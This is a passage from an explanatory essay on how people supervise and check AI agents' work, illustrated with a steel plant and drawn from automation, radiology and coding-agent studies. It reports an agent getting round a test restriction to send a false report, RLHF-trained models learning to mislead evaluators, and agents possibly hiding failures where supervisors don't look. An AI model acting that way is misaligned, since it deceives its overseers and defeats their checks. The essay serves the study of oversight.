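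Some decisions, like which of two customers should wait, belong to the supervisor however good the agent is, because they depend on the plant's priorities. The supervisor can give the agent a rule in advance, such as never delaying a hospital's order, and have it ask about cases the rule doesn't cover.

For decisions that are easy to reverse, the supervisor can let the agent start and step in later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. She keeps the power to stop a project, but stopping it causes a loss, so she does it only when continuing would cause a larger one. This works for a furnace schedule, which she can change until the housings go into the furnace, but it works badly for the choice of alloy, which can't be reversed once the foundry has poured the steel. Approval should come just before such a point, while there is still time to think. The model predicts that people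 check urgent proposals least, so she will probably approve a request with little checking if it arrives when the ladle is already full.

The manager should also revisit these arrangements. If she has approved the last fifty proposals of some kind without changing any, the agent may be so good that reviewing them wastes her time, or she may be missing its mistakes. To find out, somebody who knows the work can slip in a clearly wrong proposal, as the research vendor did with the testers, and see whether she stops it.

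## Watching the work while it runs

A planted mistake shows whether the manager reads the proposals she approves, but some problems arise without a proposal for her to review. Suppose the agent is running an approved tempering cycle at night and a temperature sensor in the furnace starts to drift. The agent holds the reading at 650 °C, as the cycle requires, but the steel is actually at 690 °C and getting softer than it should. The agent has nothing to submit for approval, so somebody has to notice that the sensor is wrong.

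People have had this kind of job since the first autopilots and automated control rooms, and psychologists have studied how well they do it.

### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers who automate most of the work in an industrial plant often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove her from the system. But they leave her the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

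The first difficulty is attention. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

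The supervisor also has to know what normal operation looks like. This is hardest in batch processes, where the right value changes from minute to minute. In heat treatment, for example, a furnace at 400 °C may be on course an hour into a cycle and badly wrong two hours later.

The third difficulty is speed, which Bainbridge thinks makes the task impossible as usually stated. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster and take more into account than a person can. Nobody can then check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If the plant automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

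Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the furnace with the drifting sensor, the temperature chart looks perfect because the agent adjusts the burners to keep it that way. The gas meter would show the furnace using more gas than usual for that load, but the manager would have to know that gas consumption can be used to check the temperature.

Unlike the controllers Bainbridge wrote about, an agent can explain in plain language what it is doing, and a second agent can read the furnace data all night without getting tired. This helps with attention but less with the drifting sensor, because an agent that has only the false reading will report in good faith that the temperature is correct. Bainbridge also saw that someone still has to monitor an automatic monitor. Where a person must follow the details, she recommended making the computer decide by methods and at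 a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

### Trusting too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do what remains.

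Operators can cause losses by trusting automation too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

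False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good alarm can produce many of them. Suppose one furnace cycle in 500 goes wrong, and an alarm sounds in 99% of the bad cycles and 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 cycles, it sounds for about two bad cycles and 50 good ones, so a manager who ignores it will be right 25 times out of 26. A less sensitive alarm would interrupt less often but miss more bad cycles. Someone who knows furnaces could instead check each alarm, because she may be able to tell within a minute or two whether it is false.

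Misuse takes two easily confused forms, automation bias and complacency. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well for a long time. A complacent manager doesn't open the furnace records. A manager with automation bias does, but accepts the agent's note that the cycle went normally without looking at the gas consumption.

### Which parts of the work to automate

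The four-stage model that Alenezi applied to agents was meant to help designers with this problem. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the stage of choosing an action, for example, a system might offer a list of options, act unless a person vetoes it, or act without asking. A plant could let an agent diagnose furnace faults by itself but leave every remedy to a person.

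The "lumberjack effect" is the usual account of what people lose as automation does more. More automation improves the work while everything functions but makes things worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The idea rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis by several of the same researchers, covering 18 experiments.

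Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated and ranked their results, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher result, −1 if every increase went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no relation.

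| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, so a small performance loss in every experiment would produce the same tau as a large one. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no relation and two found an improvement.

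The effect was stronger in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people stay aware of a situation when they have to choose what to do about it. This is plausible, but the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory, because the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown.

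If the explanation is right, a plant that expects someone to take over in an emergency should have that person choose at least some of the actions in ordinary operation. At the pump-housing plant, the agent might diagnose a furnace fault and leave a person to pick the remedy. But the meta-analysis found no safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk.

### A dispute about real operators

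Most of the people in those experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four give the theory little support. In one, air traffic controllers showed no relation between automation and any of the measures. That result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because a tie in the ranking can mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. In another, military personnel planning routes for drones did worse with more automation even when it worked. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, as the theory predicted.

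The same two researchers then analysed a more realistic experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed nuclear operating crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a power plant. They used a computer system to carry out procedures, manually in one condition and with three different degrees of automation in the others. When the system did more, the crews handled failures no worse and their situation awareness improved.

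Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The "failure" was a plant valve that didn't close, while the system helping the crews kept working. Help that doesn't fail could easily make people better at dealing with a stuck valve. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking which plant readings were important, which a well-trained operator might know without knowing the current readings. Each condition had only eight crews. The crews also reported more problems from being out of the loop as the automation increased.

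The first objection seems to me the decisive one for anyone supervising an agent.

The experiment shows that automation can help experts with a fault in the plant, but not how they would cope if the automation gave wrong instructions or followed a false reading.

That kind of failure has killed people. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that it was already at ground level. Like the agent with the drifting furnace sensor, the automatic throttle worked as designed on a wrong measurement, and it cut the engines to idle for a landing. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed until it was too late to recover, and nine people died.

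### Does expertise protect the watcher?

Expertise helps people recognise a fault they look at, but it doesn't reliably make them look. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency was most likely when people had several tasks to do at once, and practice didn't eliminate it. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

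Studies of pilots show how strong the bias can be. In a simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots received an automated message that an engine was on fire, while the other indicators showed that the engine was normal. Every pilot who faced this event shut the engine down, and many later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

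The clearest comparison between levels of experience comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
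|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When radiologists were given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups did almost equally well, so a hospital would hardly have seen a difference between them on ordinary days. After a year without trouble, a plant could likewise wrongly conclude that its operations manager watches the furnaces as well as a metallurgist would.

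The radiologists had to look at every image, which makes their task closer to checking than to watching. A metallurgist responsible for a furnace that runs well for months also has the problem of staying attentive. Experiments may understate this problem, because they usually include several failures in one session, and people notice failures better after the first. On the other hand, most experiments scatter the failures at random, while in real work an experienced operator can learn when the automation is more likely to fail, such as with unusually thick castings, and pay more attention then. A beginner can learn this too, but only if somebody tells her which castings are unusual.

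To catch a fault, a person has to look at the right record and recognise what is wrong with it. Suppose a metallurgist reads one furnace record in five and recognises 90% of the faults in those she reads, so she catches 18% of all faults. A manager who reads every record but recognises only 10% of the faults catches 10%. Now suppose an alarm flags 95% of the faulty cycles. The metallurgist now catches at least 86% of faults, while the manager gains nothing because she was already reading every record. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a plant gets little benefit from an expert who rarely sees the faulty records or from an alarm that nobody can interpret.

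### How many agents one person can watch

Expertise also affects how many agents a person can supervise at once without leaving any idle, which is called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who worked on controlling several robots at a time, introduced the measure in 2003. Jacob Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues published the usual formula in 2005:

Fan-out = *U*/*I* + 1

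*U* is the time an agent can run unattended, and *I* is the time each intervention takes. If each agent at the plant runs for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help, a supervisor can help five others while the first one runs, and so can handle six in all. A supervisor who needs 25 minutes to understand and deal with each problem can handle only 50/25 + 1, or three.

A supervisor who needs 25 minutes to work out what an agent is doing may still be competent. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even an expert has to build up a similar picture when she turns to an agent she hasn't thought about for an hour.

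The simple formula also assumes that agents never wait for attention. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected this in work on controlling several drones, by adding the average waiting time *W* to the time each intervention takes:

Fan-out = *U*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the expert who needs 10 minutes per problem takes 15 minutes on average to get to it, her fan-out falls from six to three. Slow noticing then reduces her fan-out as much as slow understanding reduced the other supervisor's.

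Even the corrected figure is a maximum. A supervisor who runs six agents by the first formula has no time left for anything else, and problems don't arrive at regular intervals. The supervisor can perhaps leave an agent's question about a delivery date for an hour, but can't leave a furnace full of hot steel that long.

The formula also depends on what counts as running unattended. For robots, unattended time meant the time before performance dropped below an acceptable level. The manager might believe her furnace agent can run all night because it never stops to ask for help, but a metallurgist who knows that the sensors drift might want to check it every four hours. Not knowing about such problems can therefore make a person's fan-out look higher than it is.

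Nobody can watch a thousand agents this way. If each intervention took 10 minutes, every agent would have to run for almost seven days without help. A person in charge of that many has to supervise whatever coordinates them and rely on it to report trouble.

### Do agents weaken the people who watch them?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies now build and use agents makes people worse at supervising them.

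The argument begins with the supervisor's workload. She uses the agent for her own purposes and must also judge whether its actions are safe. To do this well, she has to keep track of its plan, tools and past actions, as well as the text it produces faster than she can read. She takes shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses practice at it.

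Training could then make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well, a tired supervisor who approves everything rewards whatever is easiest to approve. Agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple-looking plans that discourage questions. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect might also hide failures there. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and no experiment in their paper shows it happening.

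Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but the evidence that people are getting worse is weak. Much of it is users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many of an agent's errors a supervisor misses.

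Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their own proposals are tools. But they reply that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that an explanation can fix the agent's answer in a reader's mind before she has formed her own. They add that no display will help a supervisor who is exhausted or doesn't know the work. This is probably their strongest reply, since it fits the experiments on automation bias.

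Mitchell and colleagues dispute the third view, that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI more closely with what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time, and that AI trained on human approval inherits the weaknesses of the people who approve.

A weaker supervisor can still get better results if the agent improves enough. Suppose an older agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 jobs and an alert supervisor catches 90% of them, so five get through. If a newer agent makes one mistake in 1,000 jobs and an inattentive supervisor catches only 20% of its mistakes, an average of 0.8 get through. The plant is better off with the newer agent unless the remaining mistakes are far more harmful. At a foundry they might be, because people already know how to test for most of the common mistakes.

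### Arranging the watch

The safest arrangement doesn't depend on anyone watching. Suppose a company lets an agent use the live internet during tests, and the agent gets around a restriction and sends a false report through a public website. Even people who know the agent well could miss this for weeks among thousands of harmless actions. Cutting off internet access during tests would prevent the false report from being sent.

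A plant that can't remove the risk can arrange the work so that less depends on anyone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw records. They also suggest having the supervisor write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's. A metallurgist, for example, could record the gas consumption she expects from a cycle before reading the agent's report. This would do little for the manager, who has no basis for an estimate.

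Another suggestion is to measure how the supervisor reviews the agent's work. If her reviews get shorter while the work gets more complex, or she stops asking for evidence when more is at stake, she may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a supervisor who knows the plant times her reviews can leave the page open without reading it.

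To catch the sensor's drift, the plant could fit a second sensor of a different type and sound an alarm whenever the two disagree by more than 10 °C. A metallurgist would choose the limit and decide what the night shift should do when the alarm sounds. The manager could then run the system without her and have a technician feed in a false reading once a month to check that the alarm still works.

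## Checking and accepting the result

When the furnace opens in the morning, somebody has to decide whether the housings can ship. The hardest faults to catch then are silent defects, such as brittleness from slow cooling. They pass the visible checks and show up only under closer examination or in later use.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find silent defects in an agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as adding up a member's charges or merging overlapping classes in a timetable. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the result. They could hand in the code only after it passed hidden checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

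In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, and the checks passed.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. The six people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A study of 36 people could easily miss a small effect, but frequently delegating to AI clearly didn't make people good at checking its work.

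Participants' confidence was almost useless for detecting failures. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed.

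They also spent longer on the tasks where they recognised the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 on the others. Some of that extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects.

### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did check the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what they did in each of the 71 cases:

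| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the defect, but didn't realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after testing a specific risk | 26 |
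| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from people who checked without a particular fault in mind. When participants tested a specific risk, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases.

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often, and their checks seemed better targeted. Part of the improvement may come from practice. But showing people what they missed takes little effort, and a plant could do the same with its own past faults.

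An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Activity and evidence

In the billing task, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero but the faulty code returns $50.

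A check provides evidence about a fault only if the fault would probably change the result. Running more checks that a faulty product would also pass adds no evidence. The same test can provide evidence about one fault but not another. For example, a hardness test would detect housings that a drifting sensor had left too soft, but not housings that slow cooling had made brittle.

A person has to know how the work might be wrong to choose a test that would reveal the problem. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the timetable task, where the code merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began. Someone who runs a class timetable would probably have tried back-to-back classes early on, since timetables are full of them. The experiment recorded participants' knowledge of Python but not of timetables, so it may understate how much domain expertise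 helps.

Some faults are visible only to people who know a convention of the trade. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one in a function that calculates the reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The correct reserve was 30 minutes for a jet and 45 for a piston aircraft, and the faulty code swapped them. The error looks plausible because a bigger aircraft might seem to need a bigger reserve. Tests written in advance with the correct figures caught this fault and all the others in the experiments. But the tests targeted faults Zietsman already knew about, so ordinary tests would do worse.

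A test also has to be independent of the work it checks. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written by an AI agent. One fault in it stayed hidden because the code that stored data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out. The plant would make the same mistake if it checked a tempering cycle using the drifting sensor's record, which would show 650 °C even if the true temperature was different.

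A supervisor who approves tests written by the agent may still accept faulty work. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend programs in stages. The agents' own checks covered every acceptance criterion in about two-thirds of the stages, but 45% of those stages still failed hidden tests.

People aren't good at spotting bad tests either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions about what a function's output must satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Adding a plain-language explanation didn't help overall.

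Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* found differences by experience. This may be because Kaufman and Murali's participants judged a test someone else had written, while Dissanayake's had to think of one. Experience may help more with thinking of what could go wrong than with judging an existing test, but neither study tested this.

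### When a check is worth its cost

The rule for reviewing an agent's proposals also applies to finished work. A check is worth making if *pdL* is more than the check costs, where *p* is the chance of a silent defect, *d* is the chance that this particular checker finds it, and *L* is the loss if the defective work goes into use.

Suppose 5% of the agent's changes to heat treatment have a silent defect, and that each defect would cost $200,000 in recalls and replacements. Unchecked, a change then costs the plant $10,000 on average. Here is what a check would save at the detection rates from *Looks Fine to Me*:

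| Checker | Chance of finding a defect | Average loss avoided | Chance of a defect in work she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 16.7% | $1,670 | 4.2% |
| Intermediate | 39.1% | $3,910 | 3.1% |
| Advanced | 57.1% | $5,710 | 2.2% |

Even the beginner's check is worth making if it costs less than $1,670, and the advanced checker is worth paying up to $4,040 more for. But the beginner's approval only lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to 4.2%. If the plant drops another safeguard because she approved the result, it could easily end up worse off than if she hadn't checked it.

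The rates come from very small groups. The beginners fixed about two of 12 defects, and the advanced programmers about eight of 14. The rough 95% range for beginners is 5–45%, so a beginner's check could be worth $500 to $4,500. For advanced programmers the range is 33–79%, so a check could be worth $3,300 to $7,900. The ranges overlap, and they apply to short Python functions rather than to steel.

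The value of a check depends at least as much on the kind of fault as on who is checking. It would range from about $800 on the experiment's hardest task to $7,500 on the easiest, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers.

The table may also be too optimistic because people are more likely to miss defects when they are rare. A third of the tasks in the experiment had a silent defect, compared with one in 20 at the plant. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers.

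In that experiment, detection fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. The same proportional drop would reduce the value of the advanced check from $5,710 to about $4,300. Searching an image is different from thinking of a test, though, so the true drop could be larger or smaller. A plant can estimate its own detection rate by deliberately introducing faults, much as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of bags.

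### What a second checker adds

If two checkers make independent errors, a defect gets past both with probability (1 − *d*)². *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a checker who finds 70% of faults. A second checker with the same ability would raise the share found to 91%. In the heat-treatment example, two advanced checkers would find 81.6% of defects, so the second would add $2,450 to the first one's $5,710.

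Two independent beginners would find only 30.6%, far less than one advanced checker would. It would take five beginners to match her, and real beginners would probably do worse because their gaps in knowledge tend to overlap. For example, five people who have never heard of embrittlement won't ask for an impact test.

How much the second checker adds depends on how far the two people's errors overlap. If they are equally good and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the second one is worth

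(1 − *ρ*) × *d*(1 − *d*) × *pL*

The second advanced checker adds about $1,220 if the correlation is 0.5 and nothing if it is 1. Correlation can have a large effect even when checkers are very accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they share errors.

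Errors also overlap when the second checker sees the first one's result. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others got boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was very reliable but missed five defects. Those working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups went over nearly the whole board and took their time, so a manager watching them would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

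Hospitals have a similar problem when a second nurse checks medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that the nurses observed carried out more than 90% of the required second checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases the second nurse already knew something about the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched images for rare targets. Second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they couldn't. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases, so a second check can still improve detection even if it isn't independent.

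The plant should therefore have the second checker work without seeing the first one's conclusions, and ideally choose her own tests. It should also pick someone with different knowledge, because a design engineer and a metallurgist are likely to miss different faults. AI checkers can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

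### When output grows faster than checking

These calculations assume that somebody has time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that didn't have enough time for this. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

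Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. More people were also writing code, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
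| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes made without human review has grown faster than their share because the total was also growing. If 11% of changes went without human review before, and 32% of three times as many do now, the number has risen about ninefold.

The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they didn't seem to make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but point out that such measures miss many defects and cover only a short time. People reverse a change after they notice a problem, so a defect won't appear in the count until somebody finds it.

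The automated reviews may also have caught some of what people missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs in public projects, though AI reviewers did considerably worse on companies' private code.

The company is an extreme case, with no limit on its spending on AI tools. But people are reviewing less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. Before those developers had agents, people already reviewed only around 50% of their changes, so the agents account for only part of the gap.

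He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. A company should set targets for how many changes people review and how closely, decide in advance which ones may be accepted without human review, and track the code that nobody reads any more.

### An acceptance procedure

The people who know the work should set the tests before the agent starts. At the pump-housing plant, the metallurgist would specify the impact test and the passing score before the agent proposes a new furnace cycle. If she waits until the housings are finished and a customer is expecting them, everyone will have a reason to choose a test that the housings pass.

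The operations manager should also ask to see the test run on steel that has been deliberately made brittle. If that steel passes, passing the test isn't evidence of toughness. She can ask for this without knowing any metallurgy, and it protects her from approving a test that merely sounds right.

Nobody can check everything, so the plant should spend its checking time where each hour prevents the most loss. Suppose 5% of changes have a defect, and an engineer finds 57.1% of defects. A new furnace cycle takes her four hours to review, and a defect in it could cost $200,000, so each hour of checking saves about $1,430 on average. A change to a fixture that holds housings during machining takes one hour to review, and a defect could cost $10,000, so an hour of checking saves about $290. A reworded work instruction takes half an hour, and a defect could cost $1,000, so checking saves about $57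 per hour.

If her time costs $100 an hour, she should review every furnace cycle and a random sample of fixtures, as many as she has time for. The work instructions aren't worth checking routinely, but she should still look at a few at random, because the 5% figure is a guess and the agent's error rate may change when the plant installs a new model. She should also check complex work more closely. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large and varied code changes, and they advise developers to put more effort into reviewing complex ones.

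Full examinations, like approvals, belong just before a step that is hard to reverse, but the plant can also postpone that step. It could run one furnace load with the new cycle, keep those housings in the warehouse until the impact tests are done, and only then use the cycle for customers' orders. If a test failed, the plant would lose one load of steel but would not have to recall housings from customers.

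The same applies to work that the agent will build on. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that when nobody verifies a coding agent's changes, it builds on its own mistakes in later requests. If the agent calculates a minimum wall thickness from a wrong toughness value, every housing it designs afterwards will repeat the error. An engineer should confirm the toughness value before the agent starts the second design, while there is only one drawing to correct.

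All of this limits how fast the plant can use the agent's work. If the metallurgist has time to examine only two new furnace cycles a week, the plant should put no more than two a week into production, even if the agent proposes ten.

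## Tools that stand in for the supervisor's expertise

If the metallurgist at the pump-housing plant can examine only two furnace cycles a week, the plant would gain a lot from tools that do part of her work or let the operations manager do it. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. They have tried using AIs to critique work, having AIs debate each other, and splitting a task into simple parts. Proof and simulation are older tools, used by mathematicians and engineers. All of these reduce what the supervisor has to know, but somebody still has to know what to check with them.

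### AI critics

An AI critic reads another AI's work and lists the faults it finds. In an early experiment at OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these examples and could also count how many of the planted bugs a reviewer caught.

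CriticGPT caught many more bugs than human contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when told to criticise the code. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred a model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

These contractors had a fair amount of Python experience, but McAleese and colleagues noticed that they sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task required. The result is more relevant to the operations manager because she is in a similar position. A critic gives her ideas about what could be wrong. This helps because participants with no particular fault in mind accounted for most of the silent defects that people missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues' more recent test of AI reviewers confirms that critics can find real faults.

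The manager still has to decide whether each objection is right, because CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. But they could read the code, and the manager can't tell from reading eight objections to a furnace cycle which ones are right.

The supervisor can ask the critic to add a test to each objection, with a result that depends on whether the objection is right. For example, "Slow cooling may make this steel brittle" would come with an instruction to break one sample that cooled slowly and one that cooled fast, and compare them. A technician can do that without the metallurgist. Objections that have no cheap test go to the metallurgist, who then has to answer a specific question instead of reading a whole report.

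### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. A system can therefore earn rewards by being persuasive as well as by being correct. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a short program or an answer about a long story was correct.

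After the training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were not correct any more often. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the story questions and 18 for the programs.

The researchers also trained models with a reward only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew much less. For the story questions, the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the reward caused most of the problem. It also means that a plant shouldn't choose between two agents by asking the manager which agent's reports she finds clearer.

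A supervisor with a whole day might do better than evaluators with ten minutes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on reviewers being rushed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation concentrates an AI's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which a reviewer can see 80. Training removes 70 of the visible ones and none of the others. The agent's work has improved, but the reviewer can see only 10 of the remaining 30 mistakes. Her detection rate has fallen from 80% to 33%, although her skill hasn't changed.

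### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that refuting a false claim would be easier than defending it. If one AI tells a manager that slow cooling is safe, the other can win by pointing out the risk of brittleness. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

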